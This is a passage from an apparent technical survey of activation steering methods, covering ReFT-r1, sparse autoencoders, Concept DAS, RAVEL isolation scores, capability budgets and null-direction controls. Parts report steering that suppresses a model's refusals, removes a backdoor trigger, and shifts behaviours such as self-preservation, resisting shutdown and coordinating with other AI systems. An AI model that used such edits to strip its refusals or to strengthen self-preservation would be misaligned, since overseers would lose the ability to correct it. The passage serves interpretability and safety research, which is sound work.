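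Training a direction on the model's outputs targets steering directly. The simplest objective maximises the probability of example responses y while adding w to every activation:

maximise Σ log P(next token of y | prompt, earlier tokens of y, h + w)

ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AxBench*, combines this objective with detection. It reads each token's activation as a = max(0, w·h), averages the k largest readings in the text to get ā, and adds āw to every token. Its loss is

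−Σ log P(next token of y | edited activations) + λ Σ |a|

where the second sum covers only the tokens outside the top k. This penalty pushes w towards responding to a few relevant tokens and ignoring the rest. The same vector has to detect the concept and produce it.

Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of learned directions, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Leaving out one constant, it computes

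a = f(W_enc h + b) and ĥ = W_dec a

where f sets small values to zero. Training penalises the error between h and ĥ and discourages using many features at once. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the aim is to undo superposition, so that each feature has a single meaning. Each one has an encoder vector, which detects the feature, and a decoder vector, which researchers add in order to steer. To steer sycophancy, they have to find a feature that matches it, usually with the help of labels that another language model wrote. There may not be one.

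### Detection and steering on AxBench

AxBench compares these methods on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most methods learn each concept from 144 examples. The detection score is the probability that a text containing the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gives each response three grades from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any grade is zero. For each concept, every steering method uses the strength that worked best on a separate set of instructions.

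| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Vector trained only on outputs | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| PCA of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference in means are equally good detectors, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well. With sparse autoencoders, too, a feature that detects a concept well may not steer well. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

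High detection scores are easy to get on this benchmark, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. The concepts came from automatically written labels for sparse autoencoder features, and many of these labels describe particular words or phrases. A behaviour such as sycophancy may be harder to detect because it depends on how the reply relates to the user's opinion.

Some of the low steering scores also reflect how researchers applied a method. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled sparse autoencoder features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's score of 0.615 for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. In a later comparison on the same benchmark, a vector trained to predict the desired text scored between 0.57 and 0.79, so the very low score for the vector trained only on outputs is not typical of that objective.

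### Concept DAS: matching the model's own outputs

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, adapted DAS to open-ended behaviours. Their method, Concept DAS, needs an ordinary prompt x and a prompt x_c that elicits the concept. It makes the usual swap along one direction w. DAS would compare the result with one correct answer. Concept DAS compares it with the full set of next-token probabilities that the model produces on the source prompt. It trains w on swaps in both directions:

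loss = JS(edited output on x, normal output on x_c) + JS(edited output on x_c, normal output on x)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, and Bao and colleagues average it over the tokens of a sample response. This addresses the problem of the weak poem, because the model's probabilities are already spread over the many ways of continuing a flattering reply. The swap also sets the size of each edit during training, whereas in steering someone has to choose the strength α.

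On AxBench, however, Concept DAS still needed tuning:

| Model and layer | Concept DAS, factor 1 | Concept DAS, tuned | RePS | Difference in means | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 1.08 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 1.07 |

With its factor left at 1, the method scored below a tuned difference in means in all four settings. After tuning, it beat RePS, which trains a vector on preferences between responses, in one setting, tied in another and lost in two. It scored below prompting in all four settings.

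Concept DAS did better at suppressing refusals with little damage to other abilities. In Llama 3.1 8B it scored 91 out of 100 for suppression, against 80 for RePS, 16 for difference in means and 1 for ordinary DAS. RePS lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 36 points, while Concept DAS left it almost unchanged. Concept DAS also had the lowest KL divergence of the four methods in all three models tested. Its weakest result was in the small model Phi-3.5-mini, where it scored 30 for suppression, against 84 for RePS.

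Bao and colleagues also tested it on a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Editing layer 16 cut the attack success rate to 0.6% on test prompts designed to provoke the behaviour and to 6.7% with the real trigger, which the training had not included.

### Programmable Semantic Interventions: requesting an answer

Programmable Semantic Interventions, the method in which Muratore and Mathis replace the causal model with a list of answers and a swap rule, can also steer the model to a requested answer without a source prompt. It first rescales the model's probabilities for the listed answers so that they add up to 1. If a model gives 70% to C and 5% each to X, P and A, the rescaled value for C is 82%. The researcher then requests a different set of probabilities q*, and the method computes an edit from the gap between q* and the current probabilities q:

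h′ = h + BG[log-odds(q*) − log-odds(q)]

The columns of B span the subspace, and the learned matrix G converts a gap in log-odds into a movement within it. If the model already gives the requested probabilities, the edit is zero. Training adjusts B and G together so that swaps within the subspace follow the declared rule and requests produce the requested answers.

On multiple-choice questions, Gemma 2 2B gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time. With the same kind of controller attached to a subspace found by DAS, it did so 81.7% of the time, and with a subspace from PCA, 83.9%. Most of the gain over DAS apparently came from training the subspace and controller together, which raised the success rate of requests by 7.9 points but lowered interchange intervention accuracy by 1.9 points.

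Results were weaker on other tasks. The model followed 64% of requests to change the carry in addition, where chance is 50%. On swaps of a city's continent, country or language, the method did worse than DAS in all six comparisons, for example 80% against 85% for continents in Gemma. In this task, the model spread its probability widely over the listed places and languages, so its own output was a poor training target.

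A researcher could apply the method to sycophancy in multiple-choice questions by listing the user's answer and the model's own, but praise for a poem has no comparable list. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that for abstract variables it may be hard to find a clearly defined set of answers broad enough to cover most of what the model might say. Concept DAS suits such behaviours better because it needs only prompts that elicit them.

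### Do the methods find the same direction?

Different methods of finding a direction for the same behaviour often produce different directions. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, the contrastive direction and the gradient-based one were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.016, although both were supposed to reduce the same bias.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared directions for detecting and preventing hallucination in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model questions about real places and invented ones, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. A difference in means separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model invent more answers. They built another detection direction from the model's output weights by contrasting cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such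 as "The". This direction also separated the questions almost perfectly, although its cosine with the difference in means was only 0.11. Many different directions can evidently detect the same property.

Their main result is a cosine of 0.12 between this second detection direction and a refusal direction, which they built in the same way from words such as "cannot" and "Yes". The cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. Galeone and colleagues interpret this stability as a sign that detection and control are separate in language models generally. A simpler explanation is that the two word lists share words. "I" is on the positive side of both directions, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the vectors for different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

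The steering results don't depend on that cosine. Adding the word-based detection direction cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. On a harder set of invented facts, adding that direction rotated 15° towards the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% with no edit to 60%, with one wrongful refusal in 55 real questions. Because the comparison was with no edit, it doesn't show how much the rotation contributed. In an earlier test on 20 invented facts, the rotation made almost no difference (90% against 85%).

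For output format, a single direction detected whether Gemma was about to wrap its answer in a code block, and adding the same direction stopped the model from doing so on every test question. But a direction computed from activations with and without code blocks was nearly perpendicular to this one. Galeone and colleagues therefore warn against using the cosine between two directions to predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

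Liu's work on medical errors also found that detection succeeded but steering failed. Liu checked that the same code could steer refusal, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* found that steering can also work when decoding fails. Its directions, averaged over worked examples of a task, often made the model perform the task even when the correct answer could not be decoded by applying the model's final output step to any intermediate layer. The answer could be decoded but not steered in only 3 of 72 combinations of task and model.

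### Why reading and writing directions differ

Park and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect different directions for detection and steering. At the last layer, the model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector for that token. Subtracting the vector for "king" from the one for "queen" therefore gives a direction for detecting gender, because its dot product with the activation is the log-odds of "queen" over "king". To find the direction for steering gender, we would compare the activations for two prompts that differ only in gender, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England".

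A concept's writing direction must be perpendicular to the reading direction of every independent concept, but it doesn't have to be parallel to the concept's own reading direction. The same is true of the storage and readout vectors that Garg and colleagues studied.

For example, suppose that one unit of sycophancy adds (1, 1) to an activation and one unit of politeness adds (0, 1). (These vectors don't all have length 1, which keeps the numbers simple.) An activation with s units of sycophancy and t units of politeness is then (s, s + t). Its dot product with (1, 0) is s, which measures sycophancy exactly, however polite the text is. But adding (1, 0) to the activation gives (s + 1, s + t), which has one more unit of sycophancy and one fewer of politeness. Adding (1, 1) instead raises sycophancy by one unit and leaves politeness unchanged.

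The cosine between these reading and writing vectors is 0.71. If sycophancy added (0.1, 1) instead, the cosine would fall to 0.10, but (1, 0) would still detect sycophancy perfectly.

This also suggests why probes and differences in means perform differently at steering. If politeness varies widely but is equally common in both sets of examples, the difference in means points along (1, 1), the writing vector. A probe classifies best by ignoring politeness, so it learns something close to (1, 0). Both can detect sycophancy, but only the difference in means steers it cleanly. This advantage depends on choosing the right examples to compare. In the hallucination experiment, the difference in means compared questions about real and invented places rather than refusals and invented answers, so there was little reason to expect steering along it to produce refusals.

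The causal inner product converts reading vectors into writing vectors. It replaces the ordinary dot product of two reading vectors, u·w, with uᵀMw, where the matrix M makes independent concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, multiplying a concept's reading vector by M gives its writing vector. In the example,

M = [1 1; 1 2]

with a semicolon between the rows. It turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), and it turns politeness's reading vector, (−1, 1), into its writing vector, (0, 1). Xiong describes the same step as a change of coordinates, after which one direction serves for both reading and writing.

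Ordinary angles can't serve this purpose, because training doesn't determine them. If we stretch or slant the space of final activations and apply the inverse change to the token vectors, every probability stays the same but the angles between directions change. Two models with identical outputs could therefore have very different cosines between their reading and writing directions.

Finding M for a real model is harder. Park and colleagues estimate it from the token vectors, assuming that independent concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For instance, knowing that a random word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. They found the expected perpendicular directions in Llama 2, but *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such directions appear almost everywhere, including where they should not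 under the theory. They are therefore weak evidence that the estimated M captures what the concepts mean. The proofs also cover only the last layer, so they give no formula for converting a probe into a steering direction in the middle layers.

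## How is selectivity tested?

No formula guarantees a clean direction in the middle layers, so researchers have to edit the model, run it and measure what changes. A selectivity test has to measure both how much the target behaviour changed and how much everything else did, because an edit can easily do well on one measure alone. Replacing the whole activation with one from another input will often change the target behaviour, and an edit of size zero will leave everything else intact.

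Tests for side effects can cover only a finite list of facts and skills, so an edit can be called selective only relative to that list. Some researchers test items closely related to the target, such as other facts about the same city, because an imprecise edit is most likely to disturb those. Others use broad tests of ability to check whether the edited model is still useful.

### Moving Paris to Asia

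*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of whether editing one attribute leaves closely related attributes unchanged. In its example, the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". The researcher replaces the base prompt's value in the subspace thought to hold the continent with the value from the source prompt. The model should now answer "Asia". The same swap on the prompt "People in Paris speak" should still produce "French". If the answer becomes "Japanese", the subspace holds more than the continent.

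The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each has four to six attributes, which for a city are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, and kept only entities and prompts on which it was usually right (97% of the time for cities), so a wrong answer after an edit is probably the result of the edit. They made each swap at the last token of the entity's name and computed three scores:

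Cause = share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value, on prompts about the target attribute

Iso = share of swaps after which the model still gives the base's value, on prompts about another attribute, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso)/2

Ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS) trains only for Cause, so nothing stops it from including the language in a subspace for the continent. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS, which also trains for Iso. For a target attribute A and m other attributes A*, its loss is

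CE(answer about A, source's value of A) + (1/m) Σ CE(answer about A*, base's value of A*)

where CE is cross-entropy and the sum runs over the other attributes. In the example, the first term pushes the model towards "Asia", and one of the five terms in the sum pushes it towards "French".

On cities that the training had not included, the extra terms made a large difference:

| Target attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Iso |
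|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86% | 67% | 69% | 92% |
| Country | 84% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Language | 74% | 36% | 52% | 86% |
| Latitude | 63% | 53% | 48% | 91% |
| Longitude | 57% | 50% | 46% | 93% |
| Time zone | 74% | 71% | 62% | 93% |

With ordinary DAS, a swap meant to change only the country left the other attributes intact 30% of the time. Multi-task DAS raised this to 83% but changed the country less often. Varying the subspace's rank shows the same trade-off. A larger subspace generally changes the target attribute more often (higher Cause) but leaves the others intact less often (lower Iso).

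### What doing nothing scores

An edit with no effect would have an Iso near 100% and a Cause near 0%, so its Disentangle score would be about 50. Measured against that, the overall results are modest:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace read by a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
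| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The sparse autoencoder did slightly worse than leaving the model unedited. For the language of a city, it had an Iso score of 92% and a Cause score of 5%, so its edits usually left other attributes unchanged but rarely changed the language.

Multi-task training can also produce an edit that leaves other attributes alone but rarely changes the target. On new verbs, multi-task DAS had an Iso of 90% but a Cause of only 9%, and it scored below ordinary DAS (49.5 against 51.8). A likely reason is that every verb in the dataset has its own past tense, whereas many cities share a country. A subspace trained on some verbs therefore transfers poorly to others, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to change nothing. Researchers can adjust the balance between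 the two goals. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, a later experiment on the languages of cities, used five training pairs about the target attribute for every pair about another one.

### Attributes that stay entangled

Huang and colleagues could separate a city's language from its continent, but not cleanly from its country. Latitude and longitude also remained entangled. All five methods that used labelled examples did poorly on the same pairs, even though their training objectives differed, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model.

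The two pairs have little else in common. A city's country largely determines its language, so a model could reasonably store or compute them together. Latitude and longitude are among the least related attributes in the dataset, but both are expressed as numbers. An edit can apparently spread either because two facts are related or because the model expresses them in similar ways.

An average over the other attributes can hide this kind of spread. Multi-task DAS had an Iso of 91.4% for latitude, the same average that would result if longitude survived only 57% of the time and the other four attributes always survived. A researcher who cares about one particular side effect needs a separate score for it.

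The scoring also treats some sensible inferences as errors. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, but an edit that swaps the country counts as isolated only if the model still places Paris in Europe. A model that infers the continent from the country would fail this part of the test even if the edit itself changed only the country. Consistent with this, the country has the lowest Iso of any city attribute under multi-task DAS. A developer correcting a fact may want these knock-on changes, so the list of things that should stay the same has to reflect the purpose of the edit.

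### Where the scores stand now

Researchers still use this test, usually in modified form. Sun and colleagues used it to evaluate HyperDAS. *SAEBench* (2025) adopted Cause and Iso for sparse autoencoders, training a mask to select which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris. One recent design, *AdaptiveK* (2025), scored about 0.6 on Cause and about 0.65 on Iso, for an average of about 0.63. Its Cause score was roughly double that of other autoencoders with similar sparsity.

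Mueller and colleagues included a smaller version in their benchmark, with three attributes of cities. In half of the test prompts the question concerns the edited attribute, so the answer should change to the source's value. In the other half it concerns a different attribute and the answer should stay the same. They report one accuracy for the two halves together. Muratore and Mathis later added a random subspace of the same rank as a baseline. These are the results at the best layer:

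| Method | Continent (Gemma, Llama) | Country (Gemma, Llama) | Language (Gemma, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62%, 62% | 51%, 51% | 55%, 57% |
| Whole activation | 62%, 62% | 57%, 53% | 56%, 57% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72%, 72% | 56%, 57% | 59%, 57% |
| DAS | 85%, 83% | 67%, 64% | 70%, 70% |

A random subspace probably changes very little, and changing nothing is correct for half of the prompts, plus any others where the two cities share the attribute. If they share it in a fraction p of the remaining prompts, doing nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5p. The 62% for continents would then mean that 24% of those pairs share a continent, which is plausible with only six continents. Only 2% of the pairs would share a country, so an accuracy of 62% would be a small but real success for countries, even though it is no better than doing nothing for continents.

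Combining the two halves into one number also loses information that a developer would want. If we ignore cities that share a country, DAS's 67% could come from an edit that never changes another attribute and changes the country 34% of the time, or from one that always changes the country and leaves the other attributes unchanged 34% of the time.

In another of the benchmark's tasks, no edit can beat the accuracy of the unedited model. The model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John then handed somebody a drink, and it should name Mary as the recipient. One variable is the identity of the repeated name. Swapping it shouldn't change the right answer, so the unedited model scores 100%, while DAS scores 98.8%. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how far the model's relative preference for the two names differs from the causal model's prediction. The error is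 5.39 with no edit, 3.69 for a random subspace and 2.08 for DAS, although Muratore and Mathis got 2.93 when they reran DAS.

### Changing one digit and keeping the rest

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because a single answer can show both whether an edit changed its target and whether it left everything else unchanged. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used Boundless DAS, the version that learns the rank, to look for the carry in four-digit addition. Dalton chose pairs of problems so that swapping the carry into one column should change exactly one digit of the answer. For example, 1236 + 2147 is 3383, but changing the carry into the tens column from 1 to 0 should give 3373.

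Dalton tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the open model Olmo 3 7B Instruct. One came after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The other was the finished model, after further training on preferences and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Each checkpoint had its own learned subspace, which Dalton evaluated on 64 new pairs:

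| Result of the swap | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits kept | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The swap changed the target digit in only 9 of the 64 pairs, so the 90.3% preservation comes mostly from edits that had no visible effect and is weak evidence of selectivity on its own. In 8 of those 9 pairs the rest of the answer was also right, which is encouraging, but 9 cases are far too few to establish that the edit is selective when it works. At the earlier checkpoint, the swap changed the target digit once and disturbed other digits in more than a third of cases.

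Dalton also used a more direct method, replacing the whole activations at layer 27 for the eight tokens before the relevant calculation. This kept all the other digits in 92.2% of cases but never produced the predicted answer.

The model may still represent the carry despite these failures. Probes could recover some information about it, and the model may spread it over several tokens or layers. The search may also have failed. Each learned subspace had over 2,100 dimensions, about half of the activation's dimensions, and Dalton trained it on only 1,024 pairs.

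Even an edit that leaves every digit intact may change the probabilities of other outputs. In their multiple-choice experiments, Muratore and Mathis therefore measured how much the edit shifted the probabilities of all tokens other than the listed answers. Across methods, edits that controlled the answer more successfully tended to shift these probabilities more. This measure covers many more possible side effects than a check of a few related facts, but only for the next token on the prompts tested.

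### A budget for lost capability

Behaviours such as sycophancy have no fixed set of sibling attributes, so researchers often check general abilities instead. They usually choose an edit that changes the behaviour, then report its effect on a few benchmarks. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) instead fixes the acceptable loss of general ability first, then looks for the strongest edit within that limit.

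Raj steered four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5) along difference-in-means directions for seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction or shutdown, self-preservation, preferring immediate rewards and coordinating with other AI systems. Each question in the behavioural tests offered two answers, and Raj measured the probability of the one that showed the behaviour.

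For each behaviour, Raj computed directions on one set of examples and used a second set to choose the layer where steering had the largest effect. The next step was to choose the strength α from a grid running from −2 to 2. Three benchmarks limited this choice: MMLU for academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge for science questions and HellaSwag for common sense. Raj calls these the protected benchmarks. An edit was acceptable if

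min over protected benchmarks of LCB(change in accuracy) ≥ −ε

where ε is the budget, set at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. LCB is the lower confidence bound, the bottom of the range of changes in accuracy that the data reasonably allow. Using the bound instead of the measured change puts the burden of proof on the edit: too little data counts against it. Among the acceptable strengths, Raj took the one with the largest behavioural effect. The frontier consists of these best effects at each budget. If no acceptable edit helped, α was 0.

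Raj then froze the direction, layer and strength and tested them on new behavioural examples and new benchmark questions. An edit passed if the lower bound of its behavioural effect was above zero and it stayed within the set limits on all three benchmarks. Freezing matters because the best of many settings ranks first partly by luck. If a researcher could pick another setting after a bad result, the final test would become another round of selection.

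The behavioural effects held up very well. Across 109 distinct edits, they averaged 12.5 percentage points on the data used for selection and 12.4 on new data, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. Keeping within the capability budget was harder. With four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering, there were 56 cases at each budget:

| Budget | Cases with an edit | Edits that survived | Survivors as a share of edits | Survivors as a share of all 56 cases |
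|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Raj reports results as shares of the edits found. At the 1-point budget, this makes the method look better than it is, because it leaves out the 32 of 56 cases where the method found no acceptable edit. Only about one in six of all cases ended with an edit that worked and stayed within budget. Of the 24 edits found, 23 still had the intended effect on new data, so most of those that failed did so by exceeding the budget.

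No model was consistently the easiest to edit. Mistral did best at 1 point, where 4 of its 5 edits survived, but worst at 3 points, where 8 of 14 did. Qwen did best at 3 points, with 12 of 14. The protected benchmark closest to exceeding the budget also varied by model. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three, so a test with only one of these benchmarks would have accepted different edits.

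### How the same edit can pass or fail

An example shows how much depends on the number of questions. Suppose an edit makes 4% of a model's answers on a knowledge test newly wrong and 3.5% newly right, for a net loss of half a point. If b is the share newly wrong, f the share newly right and n the number of questions, the change is Δ = f − b, and its lower bound is approximately

Δ − 1.96 √((b + f − Δ²)/n)

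Raj estimates the bound by repeatedly resampling the questions, which gives nearly the same answer for large samples. With the percentages held fixed, the verdict on the edit depends on n:

| Questions | Change | Lower bound | 1-point budget | 3-point budget | 5-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.5 | −3.2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 1,600 | −0.5 | −1.8 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 16,000 | −0.5 | −0.9 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

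Raj used 1,172 to 1,500 questions per benchmark, close to the middle row. At that size, an edit that flips 7.5% of answers would fail the 1-point budget even if it did no net harm, because its lower bound would be about −1.3. It would pass only if it appeared to improve the model slightly. Some of the edits selected at 1 point probably appeared to do this by chance and then failed on new questions. Raj warns that low survival at this budget may partly reflect cautious bounds rather than a real loss of ability.

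The choice of protected benchmarks can matter even more. Suppose the same edit spoils 8 answers and corrects 3 on a set of 64 arithmetic problems. The measured loss is 7.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 17.8 points to a gain of 2.2. If arithmetic is protected, the edit fails at every budget. If only the knowledge test is protected, with its 1,600 questions, the edit passes with a budget of 3 points. The edit would pass on arithmetic under the common but weaker rule of rejecting an edit only when the loss is statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. Small tests make that rule easier to pass because their intervals are wider.

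### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Raj checked the edits selected under the 3-point budget on two tests not used to choose them. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, more than three times the budget. On WikiText-2, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%. Edits that were larger relative to the length of the activations generally harmed text prediction more, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

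Raj used only 64 GSM8K problems, and the interval excluded zero in just 14 of the 56 cases. The other 42 are inconclusive, as in the example above, so they don't show that those edits are safe. The average loss also includes edits that had failed the held-out test on the protected benchmarks, so the loss among the 40 that passed may be smaller. Still, three multiple-choice benchmarks were evidently a poor guide to whether a model could work through a calculation.

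The protected list also contained no behaviours, so an edit that reduced sycophancy could have weakened refusals and still stayed within budget. Raj tested this separately by steering each behaviour at a fixed strength and measuring the other six. Steering about two-fifths of the way through the network changed the other behaviours by an average of 3.6 percentage points, whether up or down, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths tested. In the three models with 32 layers, this depth corresponds to layer 13, which Raj's procedure had chosen for 15 of 21 behaviours. Steering thus seems to affect other behaviours most at the layers where it best changes the target.

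The cosine between two directions only weakly predicted whether steering one behaviour would raise or lower the other (a rank correlation of 0.29), and it barely predicted the size of the change.

### From multiple choice to free-form answers

The measurement of the target behaviour can be too narrow, just as the list of side effects can. Raj chose edits to shift the probabilities of two listed answers, and the edits had weaker effects on other material. Raj computed sycophancy directions from questions about language research or about politics, and tried each on the other subject. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases, but was clearly different from zero in only 9. Directions that had worked on their own subject typically had a little under half as much effect on the other.

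For free-form answers, Raj used 24 prompts per behaviour and had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade the replies from 0 to 4 without knowing which edit had produced them:

| Behaviour | Steered down | No edit | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. It could reduce refusals but not increase them, and hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered. The grades have not been compared with human judgements, and 24 prompts is a small sample, so the smaller differences may be noise. But we can't assume that an edit that passed the multiple-choice test for hallucination will reduce hallucination in conversation.

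Free-form answers also revealed damage that a two-option test can't detect. Llama 3.1 was the only edited model that failed to finish some replies within the 4,096-token limit. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered against refusal and 5 of 24 when steering towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts for that model before grading, so the scores in the table leave out some of the worst failures.

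## How can one tell that the direction did the work, and not the disturbance?

Any large enough change to a model's activations will change its output, whatever the direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along a random direction lowered the share of outputs in the target category by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. So if a model flatters less after an edit along an "anti-sycophancy" direction, the edit may not have acted on sycophancy at all. The disturbance may have weakened the model's usual answer, or the vector may have some other effect, such as making the word "No" more likely.

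Researchers test these explanations with null directions, which share some properties of the real direction but lack the property being tested. The shared properties determine which explanations comparing the two can rule out.

### From random directions to shuffled labels

The most common control is a random vector of the same length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used it to check a vector meant to make Gemma 2 9B use analogies. The vector raised one score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it at about 3.22. This rules out the length of the push as an explanation, but it is a weak test because it shows only that the vector does better than directions nearly perpendicular to it. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.014 for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-14B.

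Comparing the real direction with random ones can also be unfair if the researcher tunes only the real one. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tuned the layer, position and strength for random vectors too. On a multilingual test of whether one sentence implies another, the random vectors scored within 0.19 to 1.29 points of the real ones.

A stronger control draws random directions from the subspace where activations vary most, because later layers tend to respond more to changes there. Earlier work had found that replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction changed the output far more than a random change of equal size, which seemed to be a defect of the autoencoders. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead drew random directions with the same pattern of variation as real activations,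 and much of the gap disappeared.

Vectors built for other purposes can be even stricter controls. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a task vector had a normalised effect of 0.544 in a Qwen model, compared with 0.175 for a random direction. But three non-random directions of equal length scored 0.612 to 0.665, so the random control alone would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to the task vector. In a Llama model, the task vector scored 0.824, and none of the comparison directions exceeded 0.085.

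A direction computed from shuffled labels shares even more of the real direction's properties. For each pair of examples, the researcher randomly chooses which one to label as showing the behaviour, then computes the difference in means as usual. The texts, layer and procedure stay the same. If shuffled directions work as well as the real one, the effect may come from the examples in general rather than the contrast between them.

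### Why equal length is not an equal dose

All these nulls need a strength, and giving every direction the same length can make the comparison misleading. An alternative is to match how much each edit disturbs unrelated text. If p is the model's next-token distribution without the edit and p′ the distribution with it, the KL divergence is

κ = Σ p log(p/p′)

This is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. An edit of size zero is therefore a minimum, where the slope is zero, so the first term that matters for a small edit cv is the quadratic one:

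κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

The Fisher information matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a small change in each direction. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a middle layer as F = JᵀHJ, where J describes how a small change at that layer alters the final activation, and H is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's current probabilities. By this measure, a change that raises the scores of all likely tokens equally causes almost no disturbance, because the probabilities barely change. In GPT-2 Small, the eigenvalues of F fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, so two vectors of equal length can disturb the output by vastly different amounts.

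If g is the gradient of a behaviour score s, the edit changes the score by about c(v·g). Choosing c to give a fixed κ turns this into

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·g)/√(vᵀFv)

Suppose that F has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and that g = (2, 0.5). Comparing the labelled direction (1, 0) with a null direction (0, 1) gives opposite verdicts under the two kinds of matching:

| Direction | KL at length 1 | Effect at length 1 | Length for a KL of 0.1 | Effect at a KL of 0.1 |
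|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Null, (0, 1) | 0.005 | 0.5 | 4.47 | 2.24 |

An edit along the labelled direction has four times the effect of an equally long edit along the null direction. But the edit along the null direction can be ten times as long before it disturbs other text as much, as measured by KL, so at equal KL it has two and a half times the effect of the labelled one. The comparison at equal KL is more relevant to selectivity, though it holds only for the unrelated prompts used to measure κ.

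### An audit of an anti-sycophancy direction

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) combined KL matching with three families of null directions. They steered layer 28 of Qwen3-14B along a difference-in-means direction against sycophancy. On 128 questions with two possible answers, they measured how far the edit moved the model's preference towards the non-sycophantic answer, in logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). For every direction, they searched for a strength that put the average KL divergence on unrelated prompts between 0.09 and 0.11. They did not use the behaviour scores in this search, and they fixed the pass criteria in advance.

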